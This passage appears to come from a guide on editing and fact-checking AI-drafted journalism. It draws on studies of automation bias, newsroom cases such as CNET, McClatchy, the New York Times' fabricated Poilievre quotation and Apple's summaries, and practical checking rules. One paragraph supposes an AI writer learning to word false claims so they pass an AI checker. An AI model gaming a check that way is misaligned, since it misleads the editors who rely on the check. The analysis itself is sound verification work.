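Fluency affects how much people edit, too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers asked authors to edit human-written and AI-written scientific abstracts. The authors made substantially fewer changes to the AI-written abstracts, mostly because these were easier to read. When they didn't know who had written an abstract, they were also more confident in their edits to the AI-written ones. Frequent AI users edited no differently from the others. This doesn't prove that the authors missed errors, since a cleaner text may need fewer changes.

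The audio-description study is more direct evidence, because the researchers could compare the drafts with the videos. Most editors of one draft noticed that it was missing a conspicuous instruction. But only one of 13 editors corrected another draft's instruction to "turn the paper 45 degrees", although the video showed a turn of 90 degrees. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) also reports that some edits introduced new problems. These editors were novices, and a professional describer caught at least one subtle error that most of them had left in.

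A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Good prose can mislead a reviewer whoever wrote it, but a reviewer with automation bias accepts text, sometimes even visibly odd text, because a machine produced it. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. The survey covered all kinds of office work, and people whose job is to check text presumably do better.

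*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a language model and recorded how 77 people used it to answer quizzes, summarise articles and plan trips. Those who relied on the model too much tended to skip understanding the task and copied whole paragraphs at a time. Some accepted false information even after hesitating over it. More careful users read the task properly first and worked through the material in smaller pieces.

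Warning people doesn't seem to be enough. In another experiment that the same paper summarises, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it, but particular false statements influenced their reasoning as much as before. An editor who knows that models hallucinate can therefore still believe a false statement in a draft.

### Journalists and an AI scriptwriter

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of automation bias among journalists. For 14 weeks, five journalism students turned news articles into short TikTok videos using ReelFramer, a tool built on GPT-4. A student gave the tool an article and chose a format, such as a dialogue between two characters. The tool then suggested characters, key facts and a script, and the student could accept, regenerate or edit each before performing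 the script on camera. A faculty member acted as editor and could ask for changes or refuse to publish.

The students made 26 videos and used the tool for 20 of them. The editor published 16. The editor noted what was wrong with the first version of every video and whether the problem came from the tool or the student. A major error meant reshooting the whole video, and a minor one meant reshooting part of it.

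The tool had introduced 11 of the 15 major errors and 15 of the 19 minor ones, and the students had accepted all 26. They had read the scripts, since they reported rewriting about half of each one and had to speak the lines aloud. They usually answered "I guess it seemed OK" when the editor asked why they had kept a strange phrase.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate four-week study with two professional television journalists, who made six videos. The AI tool introduced four of their six major errors and five of their eight minor ones. One journalist filmed a line about "training my own railings". When the editor asked whether this was a local expression, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing."

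But most of these errors were not false statements. The most common major error was a tone so positive that the video sounded like an advertisement, and others were excessive length and too few facts. The minor errors were mostly awkward phrases and confusing names for characters. The study is therefore good evidence that journalists accept bad text from a machine, but only indirect evidence that they miss false claims. A false claim is probably harder to notice than a meaningless phrase, though, because it can sound sensible.

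The proportions are also hard to interpret because the students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, so most errors would probably have come from it even if the students had been just as careless with their own writing. Nobody gave them scripts by a human colleague for comparison. The editor, who was one of the researchers, decided where each error had started and counted any mistake in a script drafted by the tool as the tool's, even if a student had since edited the script. The count also leaves out errors the editor missed.

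The journalists did improve with practice. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot. Two of the five students eventually made videos that needed no changes, but another student's fifth video still had to be reshot. Both professionals made videos that needed no changes by their third attempt. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the editor's criticism and the journalists' growing familiarity with how the tool behaved. They also suggest that the journalists deferred to the tool as the expert because they knew news but not short videos. If that is right, editors are most at risk of deferring to a tool when they review an unfamiliar format or subject.

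### CNET's financial explainers

In November 2022, the technology site CNET began using an in-house AI tool to write short explainers about personal finance. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, said that editors outlined each story, had the tool draft it, and then expanded and edited the draft, according to Tobitt's *AI in journalism*, a running list of AI mistakes at the trade publication Press Gazette. CNET published 77 stories this way, as many as 12 in one day. InsideHook's *CNET’s AI-Assisted Articles Are Making Big Mistakes* reports that Guglielmo said an editor "with topical expertise" reviewed and fact-checked each one before publication.

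One of the stories explained compound interest. It said that someone who put $10,000 into a savings account at 3%, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 in the first year. The saver would actually earn $300. Vice reprinted CNET's correction of 16 January 2023, which lists four more errors:

- A second example made the same mistake. The correct interest was $304.53.
- The story said that one-year certificates of deposit, a kind of fixed-term savings account, compound only once a year.
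- It gave the wrong monthly payment on a car loan.
- It confused two ways of stating an interest rate, APR and APY, and gave bad advice as a result. (APY includes the effect of compounding and APR does not.)

The draft said the saver would earn $10,300 in a year, but that figure is the account balance, including the original deposit ($10,000 × 1.03 = $10,300). An editor who only redid the multiplication would have got the same figure and might well have missed the error. To catch it, the editor had to check whether $10,300 was what the saver would *earn*.

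Futurism, the news site that had exposed the project, pointed out some of these errors before CNET did, Gizmodo reports. CNET then audited all 77 stories and corrected 41. Guglielmo said a "small number" needed substantial correction, while several had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language. CNET also edited some stories for plagiarism, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*. CNET then paused the project.

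The share of stories corrected, 53%, overstates how often serious errors got past editors, because it includes trivial corrections. CNET also doesn't seem to have audited its human-written explainers in the same way, so it's unclear how many corrections those would have needed. The tool dates from 2022 and is well behind current models.

The case is still useful because, during its audit, the same team found errors it had missed the first time. The editors evidently knew enough about finance to recognise the mistakes, but during the audit they had a reason to expect errors and may have had more time. When Vice asked about the failures, CNET answered that "humans make mistakes, too". Because they do, a review process can't depend on an editor happening to notice an error.

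### McClatchy's rewritten stories

TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* describes the Content Scaling Agent, a tool that the American newspaper chain McClatchy introduced in early 2026. An editor gives the tool one or more published staff stories and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, then writes new versions of 200 to 1,500 words, or turns the story into bullet points or a video script. McClatchy requires a person to review the result before publication.

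In April 2026, the Sacramento Bee used an AI tool to produce a new version of its reporting on Eric Swalwell, a congressman accused of sexual assault who later resigned. One sentence conflated the experiences of different women who had accused him, according to *Erroneous AI* (2026), a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The reporters who had worked on the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error. The Bee later removed the sentence but didn't publish a correction, which the column describes as an apparent violation of the policy of the paper's owner, McClatchy.

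Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president of local news, disputed that description. He told CJR that the company's journalists had reviewed the article before publication, as part of the normal editing process, and had "confirmed it was factual". He said the paper changed the article shortly after publication because one of its editors thought it was "unclear which of four anonymous witnesses" had made a statement.

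Farmer's reply doesn't make clear whether the sentence was wrong or only ambiguous. In either case, a reader could attribute one woman's account to another, which is serious in a story about sexual assault. Farmer also treats the review as evidence that the article was accurate, when the question is whether the review worked.

The reporters don't seem to have explained publicly how they missed it. CJR suggests that the tool had added work, since they now had to check machine-written copy for mistakes they would never have made themselves. They also knew which woman had said what, so they may have read the right meaning into an unclear sentence. A second reader without that knowledge would be more likely to ask who was speaking. A filter might not have helped much, because every detail in a conflated sentence can appear somewhere in the source.

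McClatchy had also told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts". At a staff meeting in March, an executive called the tool "faster and more accurate than doing it manually", as TheWrap reports, and another said the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory". Someone who believes a tool can't change facts has little reason to check its attributions, and pressure to produce more stories leaves less time for checking.

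Reporters at the Bee had little preparation either. In *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) writes that the newsroom learned of the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own story. Several unions filed grievances, arguing that the company had broken its duty to give notice of new technology.

McClatchy now has far fewer people to review AI rewrites, and a rule that the original reporter must review each one is hard to follow once that reporter has left. The company laid off at least 90 unionised staff in September 2026, and the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. In November, executives told the remaining staff that the company's traditional local journalism was no longer a viable business, according to Editor & Publisher's *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans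 to rebuild itself around AI*.

One bad sentence is not enough to estimate how often the tool's stories contain errors. CJR mentions other mistakes at the Bee, such as evening roundups that mixed up the days of the week, but there is no public count of errors or of how many the reviewers caught.

### Aids for reviewers

Software can make checking faster by showing reviewers the relevant part of a source, explaining why a claim is right, or highlighting parts of the text. Some of these aids also make reviewers miss more errors.

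Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of support in an experiment with 162 American adults. Each participant judged 15 short answers that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated most relevant to the answer. A third saw an explanation written by a language model but couldn't see the article.

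The last two rows of this table are estimates calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance figures, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three source paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
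| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, and the small differences could be due to chance. But the groups made very different mistakes. People who read explanations accepted nearly all of the right answers, but also more than half of the wrong ones. People who saw source paragraphs were, if anything, too suspicious. A publisher should prefer their mistakes, because checking a true claim again is better than publishing a false one.

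The participants couldn't tell this was happening. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgements. Those who saw explanations didn't rate them as more trustworthy than the other groups rated their paragraphs or articles, but they trusted the AI that wrote the answers more than the other groups did.

On complicated answers, such as lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with source paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to check a summary of a whole article.

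The experiment put explanations at somewhat of a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told a fairly small model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants, meanwhile, believed that a different AI was checking whether the answer was correct. A strong model that honestly looks for errors should mislead people less often. Irons and colleagues also mention explanations that argue both for and against a claim, which have shown some promise but may not remove the problem completely.

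*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Most people seem willing to open the evidence when they can. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of participants opened both available evidence passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. An editor near the end of a shift may be less diligent than participants in an experiment.

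#### Highlights

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested highlights on 63 university students. Each student judged ten AI answers to arithmetic or reading questions, spending at most two minutes on each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw answers in which the model had highlighted in colour the facts it took from the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights.

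| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

Highlights saved about 15 seconds per answer and helped students recognise right answers. They also made wrong answers look better supported than they were. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve accuracy overall in normal use, because models are usually right. On their figures, this is true if more than about 75% of answers are right.

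Overall accuracy is the wrong measure for a publisher here too. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and perform as the students did. Without highlights, they would miss about 6 false claims and wrongly reject about 208 true ones. With highlights, they would wrongly reject only about 152 true claims, which saves a good deal of work, but they would miss 9 false ones, 50% more. Checking a news story against its source is a different task from checking arithmetic, so the real numbers would differ.

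These highlights marked what the model had supposedly used as evidence. Marking doubtful passages may work better. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a laboratory study in which highlights showing the model's confidence helped people catch errors, and another in which signs of uncertainty made people rely less on wrong answers. But it also cites an experiment in which marking uncertainty word by word often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

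### Working rules for editors

This research includes almost no professional news editors. The experiments on explanations and highlights used members of the public and students, and the video-script study included only two working journalists. Editors may well do better because they have more practice at checking and more to lose from a mistake, but they also read far more text under worse time pressure. The following rules are therefore reasonable starting points that a publisher should be ready to change.

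- *Put the source next to the draft.* A few relevant paragraphs are enough to check a single name, date or figure, and saved about 13 seconds per answer in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. For a summary or a list, open the whole source, since people who had it did best on complicated answers.
- *Hide the model's explanation until the editor has decided.* A filter can flag a claim and show the matching passage without arguing that the claim is right. The editor can read the explanation afterwards, as a second opinion. This follows from the 41% catch rate with explanations, though nobody seems to have tested the delay itself in a newsroom.
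- *Highlight doubts, and leave supported claims plain.* Students who saw highlighted evidence caught 55% of wrong answers, compared with 72% for those who didn't. The evidence for marking doubts is more mixed, so it's worth a trial before everyone has to use it.
- *Check what each number measures and whom each statement belongs to.* CNET's $10,300 would have survived a check of the arithmetic, and the details in the Swalwell story could all have been accurate for one woman or another.
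- *Give somebody other than the draft's first editor the power to stop it.* The students and the professionals in the video-script study had already edited their scripts when the editor found the remaining problems. For a rewritten staff story, the original reporter's approval should not be the only one. A small newsroom can't do this for everything, and should save it for stories that could seriously harm someone.
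- *Show editors which sentences a model wrote.* Wang and colleagues recommend this so that editors know where to focus their attention. They didn't test it, and there is some risk that editors will read the unmarked sentences too quickly.
- *Train editors on the tool's actual mistakes.* General warnings did little to protect people from particular false statements, while the journalists in the video-script study improved as an editor showed them what they had missed. A newsroom can keep a file of errors from its own drafts for this purpose.

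A publisher can also test its own editors the way Irons and colleagues tested their participants. Someone plants known errors in practice drafts, keeps these drafts out of the publishing system, and counts how many of the errors the editors find. If the drafts contain 30 planted errors and the editors catch 21, their recall is 70%. This figure will probably be higher than their usual recall, since people check more carefully when they know they're being tested. Mixing the practice drafts into an ordinary day's work would help, as long as the software makes it impossible to publish them.

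## Fact-checking quotations, sources and claims about the world

An editor checks an AI draft mainly against the material the model worked from. A fact-checker marks every checkable claim in the draft and traces it to evidence outside that material, even if the claim matches the material. In the Harwick story, the fact-checker would ask for the engineer's report instead of accepting the repair cost in the press release.

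Few newsrooms can fact-check everything they publish. Der Spiegel, the German news magazine, has one of the largest fact-checking departments in the world and still can't check all its articles, according to the Online News Association's *Case Study*. A newsroom with less time should start with accusations, because false ones can do the most harm, and with quotations and cited works, because models are good at inventing ones that look real.

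### Checking each kind of claim

The fact-checker first marks each name, number, date, quotation, cited work and causal claim, and notes what evidence would confirm or refute it. Opinions and predictions need no mark, but any factual claim within them does. The checker should then confirm, correct or cut every marked claim. If nobody can confirm a claim that matters to the story, the checker can attribute it to whoever made it.

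The evidence has to be independent of the AI tool. A link, summary or transcript from the tool can show the checker where to look, but the checker must still open the original.

Fact-checkers should check the spelling of a name and the person's job title against a record that the person or their employer controls. Another news story is weaker evidence because it may repeat the same mistake. For a number, they should find the document where it first appeared, check the unit, the period and what the number counts, and redo any calculation.

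The best evidence for a quotation is a recording. The fact-checker should listen to the quoted words and to what comes just before and after them, since an accurate quotation can still be the answer to a different question. If there is no recording, the checker should use an official transcript. If there is no transcript, the checker should ask the speaker, using contact details found without the writer's help. Speakers sometimes want to improve or disown a remark, so a recording outweighs their memory.

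For each cited work, a fact-checker needs to find out whether it exists and whether it says what the draft claims. A search of a library catalogue or the publisher's website will usually show within a minute whether the work exists. To confirm what it says, the checker has to open it and find the passage.

Claims in the present tense or with words such as "latest", "only" and "current" may be out of date. Who holds an office, what something costs and whether a business is open can all change after the source was written. A fact-checker should check the date of the evidence, look for anything newer, and look again just before publication if the story is still developing.

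### One paragraph, checked

Suppose a model writes this paragraph for a follow-up story about the pool:

> Harwick council will close the Mill Lane pool in September unless a charity takes over the lease. "We can't ask taxpayers to rescue a building that has had its day," the council leader, Dana Pryce, told Tuesday's meeting. Repairs would cost £1.4 million. About 400 people a week use the pool, according to the County Sports Trust's 2023 report *Pools at Risk*. They can swim at Denby Leisure Centre, four miles away. Many families will miss Mill Lane.

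The last sentence is a prediction that no evidence can settle yet. The rest contains eight claims to check.

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pool will close in September unless a charity takes the lease | Council minutes | Confirmed |
| The council leader is Dana Pryce | Council's list of members | Her name is Dana Price |
| The quotation | Recording of the meeting | She said, "We can't keep asking taxpayers to rescue it" |
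| Repairs would cost £1.4 million | Engineer's report | £2.4 million |
| *Pools at Risk* exists | The trust's website | Confirmed |
| It says 400 people a week use Mill Lane | The report itself | 400 is the county average; Mill Lane has 260 |
| Denby Leisure Centre is four miles away | Map | Confirmed |
| People can swim there | Phone call to the centre | Its pool closed in March |

The quotation is close to what Price said, and she might agree with it. But readers take quotation marks to mean her exact words, and she never said that the building had had its day. A checker who found *Pools at Risk* online and stopped there would have approved a false figure. The checker phoned the centre because its website might still list opening hours for a closed pool.

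### The Poilievre quotation

In April 2026, the New York Times reported that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had secured a majority government. The story quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, as saying in a March speech that the "turncoats" who had left his party for Carney's should resign their seats and run again, but he had not said this. The reporter, the paper's Canada bureau chief, had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, according to the paper's statement to Cyca (2026) in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. The tool returned links to a video of a speech and what looked like quotations transcribed from it, but the words the Times printed were the tool's summary of Poilievre's comments.

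The tool had linked to a video that contradicted its quotation, but nobody seems to have played the video and compared them. Cyca, a Canadian journalist, describes a safer habit for ordinary speech-recognition transcripts, which is to find the right passage in the transcript and then transcribe that passage by hand.

The day after publication, a reader wrote to the reporter on Bluesky that she had looked up Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the quotation. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* notes that by then it had also appeared in print, on page A7. The Times corrected the story on 1 May, replacing the quotation with a passage from a speech Poilievre gave in April. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) excerpts, the paper added that he had not called the politicians turncoats in that speech.

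The substitution also changed what Poilievre was proposing. In the invented quotation, he tells the defectors to resign at once, while in the real one he says that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties.

In its editors' note, the Times faulted the reporter for not checking the tool's output. That is fair, but the paper's policy also requires editors to review anything produced with generative AI. The Times hasn't said whether an editor knew about the tool or asked where the quotation came from.

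The technology site Ars Technica had made a similar mistake two months earlier. It retracted an article because an AI tool had made up quotations that the article attributed to a real source (*Editor's Note*, 2026). The retracted story was about an AI-generated article, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Both publications already had written rules on AI. A rule is more likely to work if it names an action that someone can document, such as noting when each quotation begins in the recording.

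### Five rounds of editing and 26 bad quotations

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI affects truth, came out in May 2026. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth*, explains that it had gone through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, but 26 of its quotations were faulty. The New York Times found more than half a dozen in the parts it reviewed. According to the notes to a podcast interview (Harbinger, 2026, *Steven Rosenbaum*), some 30 people who worked on the book missed about 20 fabricated quotations.

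Several quotations in The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up by AI* would have failed different parts of a fact-check:

- The technology journalist Kara Swisher said she had never made the remark about language models that the book attributes to her. Asking her would have revealed this.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* were not in it and were also wrong. A search of the book would have come up empty.
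- Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, did say the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview and not in the book that Rosenbaum cited.
- The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first part of a quotation but said he had not said the second part verbatim.

McIntyre also said that the ideas in the quotations the Times showed him were "concordant with my work", so even an expert on the subject would have learned little from judging whether the quotations sounded like him.

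Rosenbaum writes that his editors and proofreaders challenged citations and caught the obvious hallucinations, such as dead links and false DOIs (the permanent identifiers of academic papers), but missed some that read cleanly. He had used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine language, and he believes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. His explanation fits a half-real quotation like McIntyre's better than an invented one like Swisher's. But if it is even partly right, some quotations were accurate at one stage and wrong later. A publisher can guard against that by storing each quotation once someone has checked it and using a program to compare the stored copy with the final text.

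The number of tracked changes shows how much people edited the book, not how many quotations they traced. Rosenbaum says the book now has more than 400 citations. Opening every source would take about 33 hours at an assumed five minutes each, which is too long for most news stories but reasonable for a book that took four years. For the revised edition, he paid for a page-by-page repair and confirmed Swisher's new quotation with her by text message. According to Harbinger, he advises opening every link that an AI supplies and confirming that the exact quoted words are on the page. That is a good rule, but his own essay quotes ChatGPT on OpenAI's position on truth, when a fact-checker would have asked OpenAI.

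### Two stories that skipped the check

In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that credited real authors with books, most of which did not exist. A freelancer had used AI to make the list for a supplement from King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. Tobitt reports that the Sun-Times said it had inserted the supplement "without review from our editorial team". Its chief executive, Melissa Bell, had approved such inserts assuming they would get adequate editorial review, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Can AI fact-check its own lies?*.

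Searching a library catalogue for the titles would have revealed the problem within minutes. Two of the companies involved, King Features and the Inquirer, had policies against this use of AI, but nobody had the job of looking up the books. The Sun-Times has since required licensed material to meet its own editorial standards.

Wired published a fabricated story the same month under the name of a supposed freelancer, Margaux Blanchard. It withdrew the story after Blanchard made an unusual request about payment, and later concluded that AI had fabricated it. Wired said the story had not had a proper fact-check or a "top edit" by a more senior editor, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

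A fact-check would have involved contacting the people in the story, which can be a good way to catch invented interviews. When the executive editor of The Local, a Toronto publication, grew suspicious of another freelancer, he contacted people quoted in the writer's earlier articles, and they denied speaking to the writer. Asking the writer for proof is less reliable. When editors at The Grind, a Toronto magazine, asked several suspicious contributors for proof, some sent false phone numbers and broken links. A checker should therefore contact a source through an employer's switchboard or another public channel.

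Nobody fact-checked the text in either case before publication, so the cases can't tell us how well fact-checking finds AI errors. But they show that a newsroom's usual safeguards offer no protection when text arrives by an unusual route, such as a bought-in supplement or a new freelancer.

### Der Spiegel's tool

Der Spiegel's fact-checking department has built an AI tool to do some of the early work. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and the tool then follows three steps:

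1. A language model extracts the statements that need checking, such as names, dates, places and specific claims.
2. AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task, look for support or contradictions in web searches and in what the model already knows.
3. The tool gives each statement a confidence score and flags those with low scores. It also provides sources.

Fact-checkers investigate the flagged statements and decide what is true. The department hoped the tool would leave them more time for complicated questions that depend on context. It also planned to let the tool search Der Spiegel's press database. The Online News Association warns that confidential research material would need careful protection if journalists used it for such checks.

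The case study describes a beta version, apparently from 2024. No accuracy figure for the tool seems to have been published then or since, so its benefits are plausible but unproven.

The tool may give a false statement a high score, and fact-checkers who look only at low scores will miss it. They can measure how often this happens by fully checking a random sample of the statements that the tool did not flag. The second step also mixes support from the model's memory with support from pages that a fact-checker can open. A model's memory is not evidence, so fact-checkers need to know which of the two a high score is based on.

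In a preprint, researchers from Stanford and other institutions tested 15 general models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated over 18 years. The models had to predict PolitiFact's rating on a six-label scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They struggled, but did better when given carefully selected evidence, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The test is harder than most newsroom checks in one respect, because two careful people could disagree about neighbouring labels more easily than about whether a name is misspelled.

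Evidence from an open web search may help less. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false stories, then asked again after publishing articles debunking them. One of Google's Gemini models and xAI's Grok used the new articles to answer correctly that some images of Earth were AI-generated, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. In another test, a chatbot supported a false answer with links to fake news articles, so a tool that searches the web can make a false claim look well sourced.

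Publishers should also keep a tool's unreviewed verdicts private. The social network X can show corrections, called Community Notes, with posts. CJR describes an incorrect draft note about a video of a "No Kings" protest. X's system never approved the note, and only some users could see it, but screenshots spread and led to public accusations that the broadcaster MSNBC had manipulated its coverage.

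### Errors that people make

People often supply the source material for AI drafts and make many of the edits, so a fact-checker has to look for human errors too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023.

| Type of error | Corrections | Example |
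|---|---|---|
| Wrong name of a person, place or organisation | 57 | Washington State for Oregon |
| Right sound, wrong Japanese characters | 23 | A manager's surname |
| Other wrong word | 41 | "Sales" for "operating profit" |
| Wrong number of about the right size | 29 | 30 million yen for 35 million |
| Wrong date | 24 | June 2020 for June 2021 |
| Wrong number of digits | 15 | Two tons for 20,000 tons |
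| Wrong unit or period | 11 | Per barrel for per gallon |
| Wrong phrase | 30 | "Imposed sanctions on Deloitte" for "criticised KPMG" |
| Grammar | 4 | "11th 1st" for "November 1st" |

Names, numbers and dates account for about two-thirds of the corrections. This is a good reason to check them first, though their share may be high because readers notice a wrong name more often than a wrong explanation.

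The researchers also examined 620 hallucinations from two research collections. Only one involved a wrong character with the right sound, a wrong number of digits or a wrong unit. Models more often substituted a name of the same kind, such as a different former prime minister, or a different number with the same number of digits. One collection contains hallucinations that researchers induced on purpose, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that looking for numbers that look wrong, which can catch a human slip from thousands to millions, will work less well on an AI draft.

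Iwamoto and colleagues then tested how well GPT-5.4 could find human-style errors using only the article and its own knowledge. They planted errors in Nikkei articles by replacing words and numbers, and asked GPT-5.4 to mark the wrong words. Its recall was 39% and its precision was 79%, giving an *F1 score*, which combines the two, of 52%. On 147 real errors from the corrections, the F1 score fell to 16.9%. Since an F1 score lies between precision and recall, at least one of them was no higher than 16.9%.

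The model did best on planted errors that the surrounding text revealed. It also did fairly well on wrong units and digits, which can produce absurd results, such as the researchers' example of a world-record human body weight of 635 grams. It did much worse when it needed other knowledge of the world. The researchers suggest that the real errors depended more on background knowledge. The real errors had also already got past Nikkei's editors, who had probably removed the easy ones.

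These scores are a good argument against pasting an article into a chatbot and asking whether anything is wrong. They are less informative about a tool like Der Spiegel's, because Iwamoto and colleagues deliberately gave GPT-5.4 no way to look anything up. A model can't check the spelling of a little-known manager's surname from memory, but it could find the name on a company's website if it can search the web.

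### When one model checks another

A model that checks another model's work may repeat its mistakes, because the two have probably learned from much of the same text and may have the same gaps. Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 false claims, and each of two checkers misses 30 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 9 false claims will get past both. But if the second checker misses 20 of the 30 claims that the first missed, 20 will get past both. The second checker will have caught only a third of the claims that the first missed, even though it catches 70% of false claims overall.

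Fast Company Middle East concedes that AI checking AI sounds like a bad idea, but argues that newsrooms won't hire enough people to review the growing amount of AI text. On this view, the main question is whether an AI checker removes as many errors as a person would. In the article's hypothetical system, an AI writer and an AI checker pass a story back and forth until it reaches a set level of accuracy, and a person reviews any story that falls short. The point about staffing is fair, but the loop could make matters worse if the writer learns from each rejection how to word a false claim so that it passes.

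Using a different model and separate evidence should reduce the problem. The multiple-choice tests by Goel and colleagues modestly support using a different model. Separate evidence probably matters more, since the judge in Singh and Pawar's tests missed many planted errors when it didn't have the original filing.

The evidence must also come from somewhere other than the first model. If the Times had asked a second model whether the "turncoats" line sounded like Poilievre, the model might well have answered yes. If the Times had given it the first tool's false transcript, the model would have found the quotation there word for word. It could have detected the error reliably only with an accurate transcript of the speech. Two unrelated models can also agree on a false claim if their searches lead them to the same inaccurate web page.

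A simple program can check a quotation without a model by searching the transcript or book for its exact words, and it won't accept a near match that sounds plausible. It will wrongly flag accurate quotations when the transcript contains a misheard word, so a person has to listen to the recording of those passages. A person also has to check the matches, since finding the words doesn't show who said them or what question they were answering.

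## Publishing text that no person has read

Some AI products leave no time for an editor or fact-checker to read a draft before it reaches readers. A search engine writes its answer only after somebody types a question. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 160,000 a second. A personalised podcast can differ for every listener. A phone condenses news alerts soon after they arrive, so the newsroom that sent them never sees the new wording, even though the alert carries its name.

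### Controls that don't need an editor

The company behind such a product still has six main ways to limit errors.

| Control | What it can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Estimate how often the text is wrong, and stop a bad product | Can't include tomorrow's news |
| Limits on sources and topics | Keep the model away from poor sources and dangerous subjects | People can word one question in hundreds of ways |
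| Automatic filter | Check every item within seconds | Misses some errors and flags some true claims |
| Label or warning | Tell readers that a machine wrote the text | Leaves the error in place |
| User reports | Find errors that the tests missed | Readers report only the errors they recognise |
| Off switch | Stop further errors | Somebody has to decide to use it |

A test before launch is of little use unless the company decides in advance what result would stop the launch. The test also needs to cover enough items. If testers read 300 items and find no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a product that writes a million items a day would produce 10,000 faulty ones daily.

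No editor reviews the text that a filter flags here, so the software needs something safe to show in its place. A phone can display the original headlines, and a search engine can show its ordinary list of links. Readers lose almost nothing when they see these fallbacks instead, which is a good reason to set a strict threshold for flagging.

Limiting what the AI writes about can avoid much of the problem. When Google brought notification summaries to its Pixel phones in November 2025, it restricted them to long text messages and group chats and left them off by default, according to SlashGear's *This Controversial AI Feature Is Back With iOS 26*. This restriction keeps the feature from attributing false headlines to broadcasters, though a bad summary of a group chat can still cause trouble.

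### Apple's notification summaries

Apple included news when it introduced notification summaries in 2024. Willison (2024) understood that a small model running on the phone, with about 3 billion parameters, wrote the summaries.

In December 2024, a summary of BBC alerts falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in a high-profile murder case, had shot himself. Another summary shortened a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". MacRumors' *BBC Calls Out Apple's AI Feature for Creating More Fake News Headlines* describes two more false summaries of BBC alerts, both from a single day in January 2025. One said that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship before he had played the final. The other said that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, when the story was about a Brazilian player.

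All of these errors could be detected without outside knowledge. An arrest warrant doesn't entail an arrest, and a story published before a final can't entail that anyone won it. A small entailment model might have caught at least some of the errors by comparing the summary with the alerts, though Apple doesn't seem to have said whether it used one.

Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, called on Apple to remove the feature in December, and the BBC demanded an urgent fix. Apple first promised to make clearer which text its software had written, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. It also said that the summaries were optional and that user feedback was helping to improve them. With a clearer label, readers would have known to blame Apple for the Mangione headline, but some would still have believed it. iPhone users could report bad summaries, but as of early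 January Apple had not disclosed how many had done so.

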